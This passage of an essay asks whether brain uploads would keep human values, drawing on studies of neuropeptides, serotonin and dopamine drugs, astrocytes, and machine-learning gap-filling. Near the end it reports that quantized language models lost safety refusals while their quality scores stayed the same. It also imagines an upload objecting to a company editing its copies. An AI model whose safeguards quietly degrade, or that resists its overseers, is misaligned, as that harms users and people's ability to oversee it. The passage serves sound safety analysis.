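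A search of the whole dataset found that 53 of the 1,310 pairs seem to communicate entirely outside synapses. Randi and colleagues consider this a lower bound on communication outside synapses, since many other pairs probably use both routes. Peptides can also reverse a connection's apparent effect. One temperature-sensing neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner with glutamate but excites it, because it also releases a neuropeptide.

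Some of these signals took less than a second, which counts against davidad's argument that fast thought leaves no time for chemicals to travel farther than across a synapse. But a worm's head is tiny, and Randi and colleagues warn that neuropeptides may be slower, weaker or more local in a mammal's much larger brain. The experiment is also limited because the engineered worms moved far less than normal ones, even when free. The fit to the wiring was still poor in the mutants, so something else must also be wrong with the simulation.

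Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues mapped where neuropeptide signals could travel. They counted one neuron as connected to another if the first makes a neuropeptide, the second has a receptor for it, and their fibres run through the same part of the body.

| Network in the worm | Share of possible connections that exist |
|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% |
| Monoamines | 2.4% |
| Neuropeptides, if they travel only within a bundle of fibres | 34% |
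| Neuropeptides, if they also travel between nearby bundles | 44% |

Only about 5 percent of the pairs of neurons that neuropeptides connect also share a chemical synapse. Two neurons called CAN have no chemical synapses, yet peptides connect them to much of the nervous system. Eighteen different combinations of peptide and receptor connect another type of neuron, AVD, to an oxygen-sensing neuron.

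These connections could exist given the worm's chemistry, but no one has observed signals passing through them. Since Randi and colleagues found reliable responses in only 6 percent of pairs, most of the possible peptide links are probably weak, slow or active only in certain states. They still may not be safe to omit, because a link that works only when the worm is starving would look unnecessary in every experiment on a well-fed worm.

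The monoamine network has about as many connections as the synaptic one, but a very different shape. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a set of stars, in which a few neurons broadcast to many others. A mistake in modeling one of these broadcasting neurons would affect all its targets in the same direction, so the errors would not average out.

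Modelers have started to test their simulations against Randi's measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) stimulates simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map like the one from living worms. Its model includes only a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement, so it doesn't show that a model of the whole worm could leave out neuropeptides.

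Mammals have the same kind of chemistry. According to Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, most if not all neurons in a mouse's cortex make several neuropeptides and have receptors for several. Nobody has repeated Randi's experiment on a whole mammalian brain. The worm results also can't show whether the missing signals affect anything like a value, so we need evidence from people who have taken drugs.

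### The price of an electric shock

In 2010 the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues tested whether serotonin affects moral judgment. They gave volunteers citalopram, a common antidepressant that makes serotonin act for longer by slowing its reabsorption. For comparison, the same volunteers took a placebo and a drug that acts on a different neuromodulator, norepinephrine. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. The sample was only 24 healthy people, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

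Siegel and Crockett (2013) report in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that the volunteers were less willing on citalopram to endorse harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was personal and upsetting, like pushing a man off a footbridge. Patients with ventromedial damage had become more willing to endorse this kind of harm. Crockett and her colleagues had expected roughly this contrast, because serotonin neurons connect densely to the ventromedial cortex.

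The effect came almost entirely from volunteers who scored high on a test of empathy. The same chemical error could therefore change one upload's judgments but not another's, so builders couldn't assume that a serotonin setting that worked for one upload would be harmless in another.

These dilemmas were hypothetical, and *Normal Human Variation* cautions against reading much into them. They concern harm to innocent people, often in cases with no agreed answer. They don't show that citalopram would stop anyone from, say, tackling a terrorist.

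A later experiment used real pain. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 people either citalopram or a placebo and had each make 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. Sometimes the chooser would receive the shocks and sometimes an anonymous stranger would. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out.

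The researchers summarised each person's choices with a number κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, for how much the person minds a shock. Leaving out a correction for people's dislike of losses, the value of an option that brings an extra amount of money Δm and an extra number of shocks Δs is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs.

The person is indifferent when ΔV is zero, meaning the money per shock equals κ / (1 − κ). Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a small profit, and the money needed per shock rises without limit as κ approaches 1.

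People on the placebo would give up an average of 35 pence to spare themselves a shock and 44 pence to spare a stranger one. People on citalopram would give up 60 and 73 pence, and over the whole task they chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger than the placebo group did. The drug didn't change how painful the shocks felt. It made some people feel slightly worse, but its effect on choices remained when the researchers allowed for mood, and was stronger in people who had received more of the drug for their body weight.

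A second group of 86 people took either a placebo or levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. People on the placebo were again more reluctant to hurt a stranger than themselves. On levodopa this difference mostly disappeared. The levodopa group would pay about 35 pence to prevent a shock to either person, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Psychiatric drugs can affect moral decisions about willingness to harm*, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the task than the placebo group did. This result is much weaker, since it was only just statistically significant and the simple count of shocks missed the usual threshold.

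No independent group seems to have published an attempt to directly repeat either experiment. Related studies mostly agree with the serotonin result. Siegel and Crockett report that people were less selfish in a cooperation game after two weeks on citalopram, and that lowering serotonin had the opposite effect. But in such games it is hard to tell whether a drug has changed what players want or what they expect their partner to do. A meta-analysis of 175 samples found that people with lower serotonin are reliably more aggressive, but the size of the effect varied a lot between studies, for reasons the analysis didn't identify. In *Preliminary evidence that sub-chronic citalopram triggers the re-evaluation of value*, Bilderbeck, Wakeley and colleagues gave 44 people in romantic relationships citalopram or a placebo for eight days, and concluded that the drug may change how people value their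 partnerships.

### Is that more than a bad week?

People differ so much on this task that the increase from 44 to 73 pence is moderate by comparison. The test statistics that Crockett and colleagues report imply that citalopram increased reluctance to hurt a stranger by a little under half the standard deviation between people, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile.

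For an upload, the more useful comparison is with how much one person varies from week to week. Crockett and colleagues tested each person only once, so their data don't include this, but we can estimate it. If the correlation between people's scores in two different weeks is r, then one person's fluctuation around their own average has a standard deviation of √(1 − r), measured in units of the spread between people. The drug's effect, as a multiple of this fluctuation, is then

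0.475 / √(1 − r).

This comes to 0.7 if r is 0.5, 0.9 if r is 0.7, and 1.5 if r is 0.9. Most psychological measures have an r in this range, so a single dose of citalopram probably moves a person about as far as an ordinary good or bad week does.

That is far from Yudkowsky's imagined upload, which a tiny skew in serotonin turns into a psychopath. Millions of people take citalopram, and their families don't generally think they have become different people. But if every copy of the doctor ran with the chemical equivalent of one dose, they would all lean in the same direction permanently, whereas an ordinary bad week ends and the next one may push a person the other way.

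### Gambling after a new prescription

Drugs that act on dopamine can have much larger effects on some people. In Parkinson's disease, the neurons that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits die. Doctors can prescribe levodopa, which helps the surviving neurons make more dopamine, or a dopamine agonist, which activates dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

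Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the largest well-known study. They found at least one of these problems in 17.1 percent of patients on agonists and 6.9 percent of the others, according to Penn Medicine, the health system where Weintraub worked. The medical news site MDedge gives the figures for each problem:

| Problem | On an agonist | Not on an agonist |
|---|---|---|
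| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a drug manufacturer supported the study, though the manufacturer had little reason to want this result. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same result in 470 patients in Luxembourg, with rates of 15.4 and 6.9 percent.

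Those studies counted how many patients had a problem at one time, but many more develop one over several years. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among those who had no such problem at the start, they estimated that 51.5 percent of agonist users would develop one within five years, compared with 12.4 percent of people who never took an agonist. Higher doses and longer treatment each increased the risk.

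None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, so patients who received agonists may have differed in other ways. But Parkinson's disease itself can't be the whole explanation. Doctors also prescribe agonists for prolactinoma, a benign pituitary tumour, and *Treatment of Prolactinoma* gives rates of 8 to 25 percent in those patients.

A previously careful person who gambles away their savings has changed far more than people normally vary from week to week, and memory tests might well miss the change. In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues followed patients for about four years and found cognitive decline in 19 percent of those who had an impulse problem at the start and 37 percent of those who did not.

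Leaving dopamine out of an upload might be easier to detect than getting it slightly wrong. People who lose most of their dopamine have obvious trouble moving. But patients on dopamine agonists move better than they did before treatment, and at any given time most of them have no compulsive behaviour.

### Passing moods or lasting lessons?

This evidence can be read as reassuring. Perhaps neuromodulators only set temporary moods around values that the brain stores elsewhere. If so, builders could give the upload a rough average level of each chemical and leave it there. Citalopram changed the price of a shock after one dose, too quickly for much learning. Corvol and colleagues found that compulsive behaviour gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. The affected patients may also have been prone to such behaviour already. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's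 disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, found that they more often had an impulsive personality or a history of similar problems before the disease.

Even on this reading, the average has to be right in each brain region. EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, describes a 2026 model of the cortex in which the same neuromodulator has different effects in different regions, depending on where its receptors are concentrated. Neuromodulators also affect each other. Newcastle University's *How the brain's chemical messengers control consciousness and sleep* (2026) describes research on how acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin interact to move the brain between sleep, wakefulness and attention. Both Parkinson's treatments increase dopamine signalling, yet Corvol and colleagues found no strong link between levodopa and compulsive behaviour. A modeler who tracked only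 overall dopamine activity could not explain the difference between the treatments.

A constant average would also make the upload too consistent, because it would remove whatever part of the doctor's day-to-day variation comes from her chemistry.

The less reassuring reading is that neuromodulators help decide what the brain learns. Many neuroscientists think that a short burst of dopamine indicates that something has turned out better than expected, and that synapses strengthen in response. *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* reports that agonists bias this kind of learning. A small change to the learning rule from the previous section shows how that could create a new preference. Let V be how much someone values placing a bet and r the result of each bet. Suppose the drug adds a constant b to every surprise:

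V_new = V + α(r − V + b).

In this invented example, bets lose 10 pence on average, so a healthy person's V settles at −10. If b is 15, V settles at +5, and the person now values a losing bet. With a learning rate of 0.02, V becomes positive after about 55 bets. The two readings predict different things when the drug stops. If the drug only changed a mood, the urge to gamble should disappear as the drug leaves the body. If it changed what the person learned, V stays at +5 until the person has new experience, and would take about 20 more bets at the same learning rate to fall to zero.

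Some of the clinical evidence fits the learning account better. In Corvol's patients, the length of treatment mattered as well as the dose. *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations* measured agonist levels in the blood of 100 patients. It found that these levels were only weakly linked to impulse problems for one agonist and not linked for another, but the length of treatment with dopamine drugs was related to impulse problems for both. However, longer treatment also gives impulse problems more time to appear, and in prolactinoma neither dose nor duration seems to predict who is affected.

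Wirth and colleagues found that 53.8 percent of the patients who began with an impulse problem still had one about four years later, and they suggest treating it as a chronic disorder. This is weaker evidence for a lasting change than it appears, because doctors decided to stop the agonist or cut the dose by more than half for only about a third of these patients. In many of the others, the problem may have persisted because they kept taking the drug.

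Both readings are probably partly right, and each matters for a different use of an upload. If the hospital starts the upload, asks it one question and then resets it, a decent average might keep its answer within the doctor's normal range. But if the upload works beside edited copies for six months, an error in its dopamine could change what it learns from every good or bad day.

### Where drives come from

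Byrnes's wider theory of the brain implies that two small regions, the hypothalamus and brainstem, are especially important for values. In his other writing, he argues that the cortex and several other large regions start life with almost no knowledge and learn from experience. The innate drives that guide this learning, such as hunger, fear and the wish for other people's approval, come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. These two regions are rich in neuromodulators. The brainstem contains the brain's serotonin neurons and most of its dopamine neurons, and the hypothalamus produces its oxytocin.

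On this view, the doctor's cortex learned her compassion under the influence of her inborn drives. An upload with an accurate cortex and an inaccurate hypothalamus might begin with her compassion intact, much as people who suffer frontal damage as adults keep the moral rules they learned earlier. It would then learn different lessons than she would from the same events, because different things would please and upset it.

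A builder could easily neglect these regions because they are small. The human hypothalamus makes up about 0.3 percent of the brain's volume, so an emulation could leave it out and still meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard.

Critics question how sharply Byrnes can divide the brain. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke think that infants start with some knowledge of objects and people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cortex starts out nearly blank. The lesion evidence doesn't settle the matter, since damage to either the hypothalamus or the cortex can change someone's personality. If Byrnes is wrong about where drives come from, builders would have to worry about innate wiring and chemistry throughout the brain.

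Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who replied to Byrnes's essay, agrees that copying all this chemistry would be far too complex and expensive. He would instead train an artificial network on detailed recordings of an animal's behaviour until the network responds as the animal does. He thinks the distribution of receptors is many levels removed from what matters for that purpose. This is a reasonable plan for reproducing behaviour, but it gives up the main reason for expecting an emulation's values to generalize like the original's.

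Byrnes's own route has a different risk. He expects that builders will have to understand the brain's drives to copy them, and that other people could then use the same knowledge to change them. He wishes builders could instead copy a kind and intelligent person as unreadable code that breaks if anyone tampers with it. He imagines, for example, someone replacing all of an upload's normal drives with a single drive to maximise a company's share price. The plan to make a thousand doctors indifferent to their patients' deaths is a milder version of this, and would be much easier for a company whose engineers already understood how the brain produces distress.

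## Must glial cells be copied?

Neuromodulators act through glia as well as neurons, so a model that leaves out glia could get their effects wrong even if every simulated neuron had the right receptors. Most of the evidence is about astrocytes.

### What astrocytes do

Astrocytes don't fire spikes. Their fine branches grow among neurons, and up to 90 percent of synapses in the mouse cortex have an astrocyte branch beside them, according to *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation*. A single astrocyte reaches about 100,000 synapses, as Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*.

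When a neuron releases glutamate, nearby glial cells called astrocytes absorb it within milliseconds, convert it to another chemical and pass that back to the neuron for reuse, as the review *ASTROGLIA* explains. This uptake is fast enough to affect rapid thought, and it can also affect mood, at least in rodents. The lateral habenula is a small region that is overactive in depression, and *Habenula bibliometrics* reports that changes in the glial protein that absorbs glutamate there altered how often neurons fired and produced behaviour resembling depression. Still, a builder may not have to simulate the uptake separately. If technicians measure a synapse in living tissue, with its astrocyte in place, the measurement already includes how quickly the glutamate disappears.

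Astrocytes also send signals. Many transmitters and neuromodulators raise calcium inside an astrocyte, which can make it release other chemicals. One is ATP, which carries energy inside cells but acts as a signal once released. The calcium may take many seconds to subside, so an astrocyte can retain a trace of recent activity in nearby neurons.

Biologists have argued for years about whether these signals matter. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* (2014) describes experiments on mouse hippocampal slices in which researchers used genetic tools to raise or reduce calcium in astrocytes and saw no notable change in the synapses. Other methods of raising calcium did have an effect, so the result may depend on how the experimenter activates the astrocyte. Several recent studies use norepinephrine, one of the brain's own triggers for astrocytes.

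### Fish that give up

A young zebrafish tries to stay in one place, so if the scenery drifts forward, the fish swims forward to keep up. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus used this behavior to study what happens when swimming no longer helps the fish keep up.

*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the set-up. The experimenters hold the fish in jelly with its tail free, project moving stripes onto the floor below it, and track the tail. Normally, each stroke makes the stripes slip backward, as if the fish had moved forward. Then the experimenters disconnect the tail from the stripes, so the fish's strokes no longer affect them. The fish swims harder at first and often thrashes, then stops swimming for tens of seconds.

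Mu's team traced the stopping to radial astrocytes, glial cells similar to mammalian astrocytes. When swimming fails, certain neurons in the hindbrain release norepinephrine, which raises calcium in these cells. The astrocytes then activate neurons that suppress swimming. Normal fish rarely pause, but fish whose astrocytes the team had made overactive were passive more than half the time, according to Janelia.

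Silencing the astrocytes has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues bred fish whose astrocytes, but not their neurons, constantly pumped calcium out. These fish spent less time passive after their swimming failed. They otherwise behaved like their normal siblings, so tests in which their swimming never failed would not have revealed the difference.

Chen's team also worked out how the astrocytes signal to the neurons. They release ATP, enzymes outside the cell turn it into adenosine, and adenosine activates the neurons that stop the fish from swimming. ATP release continued when a drug blocked all neural firing, which is good evidence that the ATP doesn't come from neurons. Caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, and fish in a caffeine solution gave up less, though they thrashed as often as before.

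When a fish is failing at something, norepinephrine therefore makes it try harder and, a little later, makes it stop by acting through the astrocytes. Chen and colleagues could remove each effect with a different drug. A fish emulation that included norepinephrine but no glia would probably try harder after failing and be slow to give up.

### Evidence from flies and mammals

Lefton and colleagues, whose paper *Science* published alongside Chen's in May 2025, found much the same pathway in mice. They found that norepinephrine weakens certain synapses in the hippocampus by acting on astrocytes, not by binding to receptors on the neurons, as physiologists had assumed. Norepinephrine weakened the synapses as much as before when Lefton's team deleted the relevant receptor from most of the neurons, but had no effect when they deleted it from the astrocytes. As in Chen's study, the astrocytes released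 ATP that became adenosine, although here adenosine made neurons release less transmitter. The experiments used slices of one brain region, so they don't show what the pathway does in a living mouse.

*GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) suggests that an astrocyte's response depends on its recent history. Astrocytes in fly larvae ordinarily do not respond to dopamine. But about three minutes after a dose of tyramine, one of the fly's counterparts of norepinephrine, they responded strongly to dopamine and several other transmitters.

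This can reverse what dopamine does. Adding dopamine normally made the larva's dopamine neurons less active, but it made them much more active when the team used a drug to put the astrocytes into their responsive state. Larvae whose astrocytes lacked one dopamine receptor crawled normally but were slow to right themselves when rolled onto their backs. Guttenplan and colleagues found a similar switch in rat astrocytes grown in a dish.

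The most direct evidence on whether glia affect how much a mammal wants something comes from rats. VanRyzin, Laraia and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing astrocyte calcium in the nucleus accumbens core increases reward valuation*, reduced calcium signals in the astrocytes of a brain region that helps set the value of rewards. They then let the rats press a lever for sugar pellets and raised the number of presses required per pellet day by day, from one to as many as a hundred. Treated rats kept working for pellets at higher press requirements than untreated rats did.

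The team fitted each rat's purchases with a standard demand curve,

log₁₀ Q = log₁₀ Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1),

where Q is the number of pellets the rat takes at price C, Q₀ is the number it would take for free, k sets the range of the curve, and α measures how quickly a rising price puts the rat off. The treated rats had a lower α but about the same Q₀. As an invented example, take two rats that would each eat 100 free pellets, with k = 2 and an α of 0.0001 for one and half that for the other. At one press per pellet they take 96 and 98, which is hard to tell apart. At 56 presses they take 14 and 32.

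The real rats' behavior was less clear-cut, because in a separate experiment the treated rats also took more sugar when each reward required only one press. But they had earned about as many pellets as the others while learning to use the lever, and when VanRyzin and colleagues repeated the work with cocaine, the drug had its usual effect on how much the rats moved around. The treatment seems to have changed how much the rats wanted rewards without much affecting learning or movement. The study used only male rats, and about 5 percent of the cells that took up the treatment were neurons.

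### Persistence and conscience

How long someone keeps trying is part of how much they care. Suppose the doctor's upload refuses to let the company edit a thousand copies, and the company keeps preparing to do it anyway. The doctor herself might object for a week, see that objecting was useless, and then decide whether to go to a regulator or drop the matter. An upload could agree with her completely about whether the edit is wrong and still sign the consent form on the second day because it gives up too easily, or keep sending the same complaint to a manager who deletes it because it can't give up.

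People also carry the experience of futility into new situations. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes an experiment in which one group of people could stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a button, while another group's button did nothing. In a later test, people from the second group didn't try to end the noise. If a builder got this kind of learning wrong, the upload could become resigned or stubborn after disappointments that would have affected the doctor differently.

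These animal studies didn't test moral judgment. The fish's astrocytes help it respond to whether swimming works, and the rat studies concerned the desire for sugar. Nobody has shown that astrocytes cause helplessness in humans, let alone that they affect anyone's views about consent. Coffee offers some reassurance, because caffeine partly blocks the adenosine receptors at the end of this pathway and drinking it doesn't seem to change people's moral values. The animal studies make it likely that a model without astrocytes would get some of the doctor's motivation wrong, but they don't show how often that would change a decision.

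### Expert guesses

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad estimated about a 30 percent chance that glia would be a blocker, compared with 70 percent for neurons' membrane proteins. He still thought it very plausible that builders would have to learn something about glia to get a functioning human mind. He was not very worried about scanning glia, because the microscopes have to cover the volume they occupy anyway, and whatever they compute probably depends on their own membrane proteins.

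That last point makes the two risks hard to separate. The astrocytes in Guttenplan's study became responsive to dopamine because more of their dopamine receptors stayed on the cell surface. A scan that showed only an astrocyte's shape would miss this. So if labelling proteins is the obstacle davidad expects, builders will probably lack the data for glia too.

Anders Sandberg suggested that glia may do a lot of computation, though more slowly than spikes, so emulating them might need a lot of memory but less processing. He complained that few people study glia, and thought describing them as completely as possible would be a good early goal. Lisa Thiergart wondered whether builders could leave glia out and represent their influence in the neurons' membrane proteins, though she wasn't sure this would save resources or capture everything.

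Steven Byrnes describes a much slower process in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. In astrocytes of the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain's daily clock, the activity of certain genes rises and falls over the day and influences when an animal moves about. Byrnes concludes that a model built from the cells up would have to simulate gene activity to get the behaviour right. But a builder who knows that these cells help keep time could replace them with a 24-hour clock, a shortcut like the one for the oxytocin neurons.

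### Could one slow variable replace them?

The same shortcut might work elsewhere. Instead of simulating astrocytes, a builder could give each brain region one number that rises and falls slowly and adjusts the neurons there. Let n be the fish's failure signal, which is 1 while it swims in vain and 0 otherwise, and let a be the slow variable:

da/dt = (n − a) / τ,  effort = 1 + n − 10a.

Here τ is 20 seconds, and a negative effort means the fish isn't swimming. When the stripes stop responding, effort jumps from 1 to 2. Then *a* builds up, and effort reaches zero after about four and a half seconds. The fish stops swimming, so the failure signal stops, *a* decays, and the fish starts swimming again about 14 seconds later. I chose the numbers to fit this behavior, but one variable is enough to make the fish try harder, give up and start again.

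The single variable *a* can adequately replace a region's astrocytes if it captures everything about them that affects what the neurons do next. To test this, researchers can bring the region to the same value of *a* in two different ways, apply the same stimulus, and see whether the neurons respond differently. If they do, one variable is not enough to represent the astrocytes.

Guttenplan's team ran something close to this test in fly larvae. They gave some astrocytes tyramine and, in others, opened an artificial channel that let in about as much calcium. Only the astrocytes given tyramine later responded to dopamine. A model that tracked only calcium would treat the two cases alike and get one wrong. Adding a variable for another chemical inside the cell could account for the response to dopamine, but not for the responses to glutamate and acetylcholine, which depend on a different mechanism.

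The timing of astrocyte activity also matters. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-timescale Computation by Astrocytes*, trained mice to move from one spot to another for sugar water while recording astrocytes in the cerebellum. Norepinephrine produced slow waves of calcium through one receptor and brief bursts through another. Blocking the receptor for the slow waves made the mice slower to switch between seeking a reward and collecting it, though the drug would also have reached that receptor on any nearby neurons. To disrupt the bursts, the team used light to activate the astrocytes whenever a mouse entered or left a key spot, and the mice performed worse. Flashing the light every ten seconds, whatever the mouse was doing, had no effect. An emulation that kept only a slow average of astrocyte activity would lose the timing that seems to have mattered here.

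A regional average may also hide which astrocytes are active. *Glial-Dopamine crosstalk*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in the nucleus accumbens, the region VanRyzin and colleagues studied. Researchers tagged the few, scattered astrocytes that had been active while an animal learned that a cue meant a reward. Reactivating only those cells was enough to make the animal approach. If activating the same number of randomly chosen astrocytes there would not have this effect, no single number can represent the region's astrocytes.

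These results are evidence against using one variable per region, but not against using simplified astrocytes. Ten variables for every astrocyte would add little to a model that already represents synapses, since each astrocyte serves about 100,000 of them. The model would need many more variables if astrocytes stored separate information at each synapse, and Sandberg's guess about memory would then look right. In either case, the harder problem is finding out what the variables should be and how they change.

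Researchers could begin with animals or human brain tissue grown in the lab. They would record neurons and astrocytes together, fit a model with only neurons and a few slow variables, and check whether adding the astrocyte recordings improves its predictions. The recordings would have to cover failed actions, hunger and lost sleep, because the fish with silenced astrocytes seemed normal until their swimming stopped having any effect.

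Thomas Papouin, who led the mouse study, has also started testing whether existing drugs thought to act on neurons need astrocytes to work, according to WashU's *Overlooked cell type orchestrates brain rewiring*. He is curious about treatments for depression and attention deficit disorder that alter norepinephrine signalling. If some of them do need astrocytes, an upload without astrocytes could match the doctor until both took the same drug, and then respond differently.

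## What happens when machine learning fills the gaps?

A team building the doctor's upload probably won't be able to measure everything the emulation needs. It might not know how many receptors each synapse has, how her synapses change overnight, or which variables describe her astrocytes. The obvious way to fill these gaps is to leave the unmeasured parts adjustable and train the emulation until its activity or behaviour looks right.

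Some gap-filling seems unavoidable when emulating humans. Zanichelli and colleagues think that single-cell recordings of human brains will probably never be possible, so modelers will have to extrapolate heavily from animals. But developers also make ordinary AI by training a system until it looks right, and emulation was meant to avoid depending on whichever rule the training happens to find.

### The degraded safety case

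The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection as part of a broader argument. It argues that a faithful human upload would be very valuable, but that any project aiming for one would first produce partial emulations, which AI companies would use to build more powerful and less human systems. Gap-filling makes this worse because, according to the essay, a project "degrades its safety case" whenever it trains a missing mechanism on how well the whole system functions.

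A mechanism that works is much easier to find than the one a human brain uses. Suppose the team doesn't know how the doctor's hippocampus stores the events of a day. It could install an adjustable learning rule and reward the rule whenever the upload remembers its patients well. Many rules would pass this test, and some would give the upload a better memory than hers. But the reward doesn't depend on whether six months beside edited copies would change the upload's mind about them as it would change hers.

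The author imagines an emulation that is just like a human for about 30 seconds and then slowly diverges as its nonhuman learning takes effect. The 30 seconds is only an illustration, but the slowest mechanisms in the brain tend to be the hardest to measure, so builders are most likely to train those. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, similarly suggests that an upload with slightly wrong learning rules would probably be coherent but would change the way long-term drug use changes people, with altered learning, emotions and personality.

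The essay also argues that lacking any one of many human features could make an upload unsafe, though it accepts that a single such flaw might not make the upload harmful overall. It acknowledges that its examples are fanciful and that real cases of brain abnormality would be better evidence. Patients like EVR provide some of that evidence.

Gap-filling weakens the safety case less when the builders have already measured more. In the earlier two-neuron example, training could find one gain because the other was known, but if ten thousand cells have unknown properties, a great many combinations of those properties will fit the training data.

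### Lo-Fi Uploading

Jacob Cannell expects more from training, and would rather train a network on an animal's behaviour than copy its chemistry. He worked on this idea, which his group called "Lo-Fi Uploading", at a workshop near Oxford in May 2023. In a comment on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he argues that a system's behaviour indirectly encodes the structure that produced it, so a network trained on enough informative inputs and outputs can recover some of that structure.

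AI developers call it distillation when they train one network to imitate another. Cannell thinks they already partly distil human vision when they train networks on pictures with human-written captions.

He would start with a mouse:

1. Fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, including some on the mouse, and record what it does.
2. Build a virtual laboratory and a virtual mouse body, using software that can trace any mismatch with the recordings back to the settings that caused it.
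3. Train a network to control the virtual body until it behaves like the real mouse.
4. Train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan, and then combine the two so that they can use whatever data are available.

He says this doesn't strictly require neuroscience, though neuroscience would help in choosing the network's architecture. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the group estimated the cost at around $10 million and planned to compare its model of a two-year-old mouse with the real mouse on new tasks. New tasks are the right kind of test because a model that had only memorised the mouse's habits would probably fail them.

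The plan's main weakness is that behaviour carries much less information than a brain. The 2026 memo estimates that describing each of a human brain's 170 trillion synapses takes about 100 bits, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits in total. Suppose that recordings of the doctor revealed 1,000 new bits about her brain every second, an invented figure that is probably generous. Eighty years of recordings would supply 2.5 × 10¹² bits, about one part in 7,000 of the total. The rest would have to come from the scan, the network's architecture or the training method.

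Much of the detail in synapses may be redundant, as Cannell could argue. But he claims only that training recovers some of the structure, and it can recover only the parts that affected the recorded behaviour. The doctor may have a disposition that would make her refuse to let anyone edit her copies. If it never affected what she did in thirty years on the wards, the recordings contain no trace of it.

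Another group at the workshop proposed testing gap-filling on artificial networks. Researchers would delete information from a trained network, as an imperfect brain scan would, and use machine learning to restore it. Unlike with a brain scan, they would know exactly what was missing. The proposal focuses on whether the network's performance recovers, but for an upload it would matter more whether the repaired network treats unfamiliar cases as the original did.

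### Equal scores, different rules

Equally accurate networks can generalize differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained a hundred copies of Google's BERT language model to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the random starting values of a small final layer differed.

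On new sentences similar to the training examples, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent on pairs of sentences in which two people had swapped roles. For example, if a doctor visited a lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. Few training examples contradicted the assumption that sentences with the same words mean the same thing, so some copies relied on it much more than others.

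This resembles gap-filling, with the shared pretrained weights corresponding to the scan. If a company trained the missing parts of the doctor's upload a hundred times from different random starting points, it might get uploads that do equally well on the ethics quiz but disagree about the edit.

McCoy's networks weren't trained to copy another network, but in distillation a student network is trained to copy a teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that students often performed well despite a surprising amount of disagreement with their teachers, even when a student had the same architecture as its teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly. Much of the disagreement arose because training failed to find the matching settings. Students that matched their teachers more closely were not always more accurate, so a student's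 accuracy is a poor guide to how closely it copies its teacher.

### Rounding a model's weights

More recent work has tested copies that keep every connection but store its strength less precisely. Developers use this technique, called quantization, to fit language models on laptops and phones. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. Such a copy is a bit like an emulation with a complete connectome and slightly wrong synapses.

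*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with more precise versions of the same models. In nine of them, text quality stayed about the same or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, whose main quality score rose by 8 points. A developer who checked only text quality could have approved all nine.

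Seven of the nine came from just 11 versions made with two methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Both methods run sample text through the original model and use the results to decide how to compress it with the least disruption. Tuning a copy on familiar examples may have protected the writing at the expense of everything else, but the comparison doesn't show this, because the other 34 versions also differed in their software and levels of precision.

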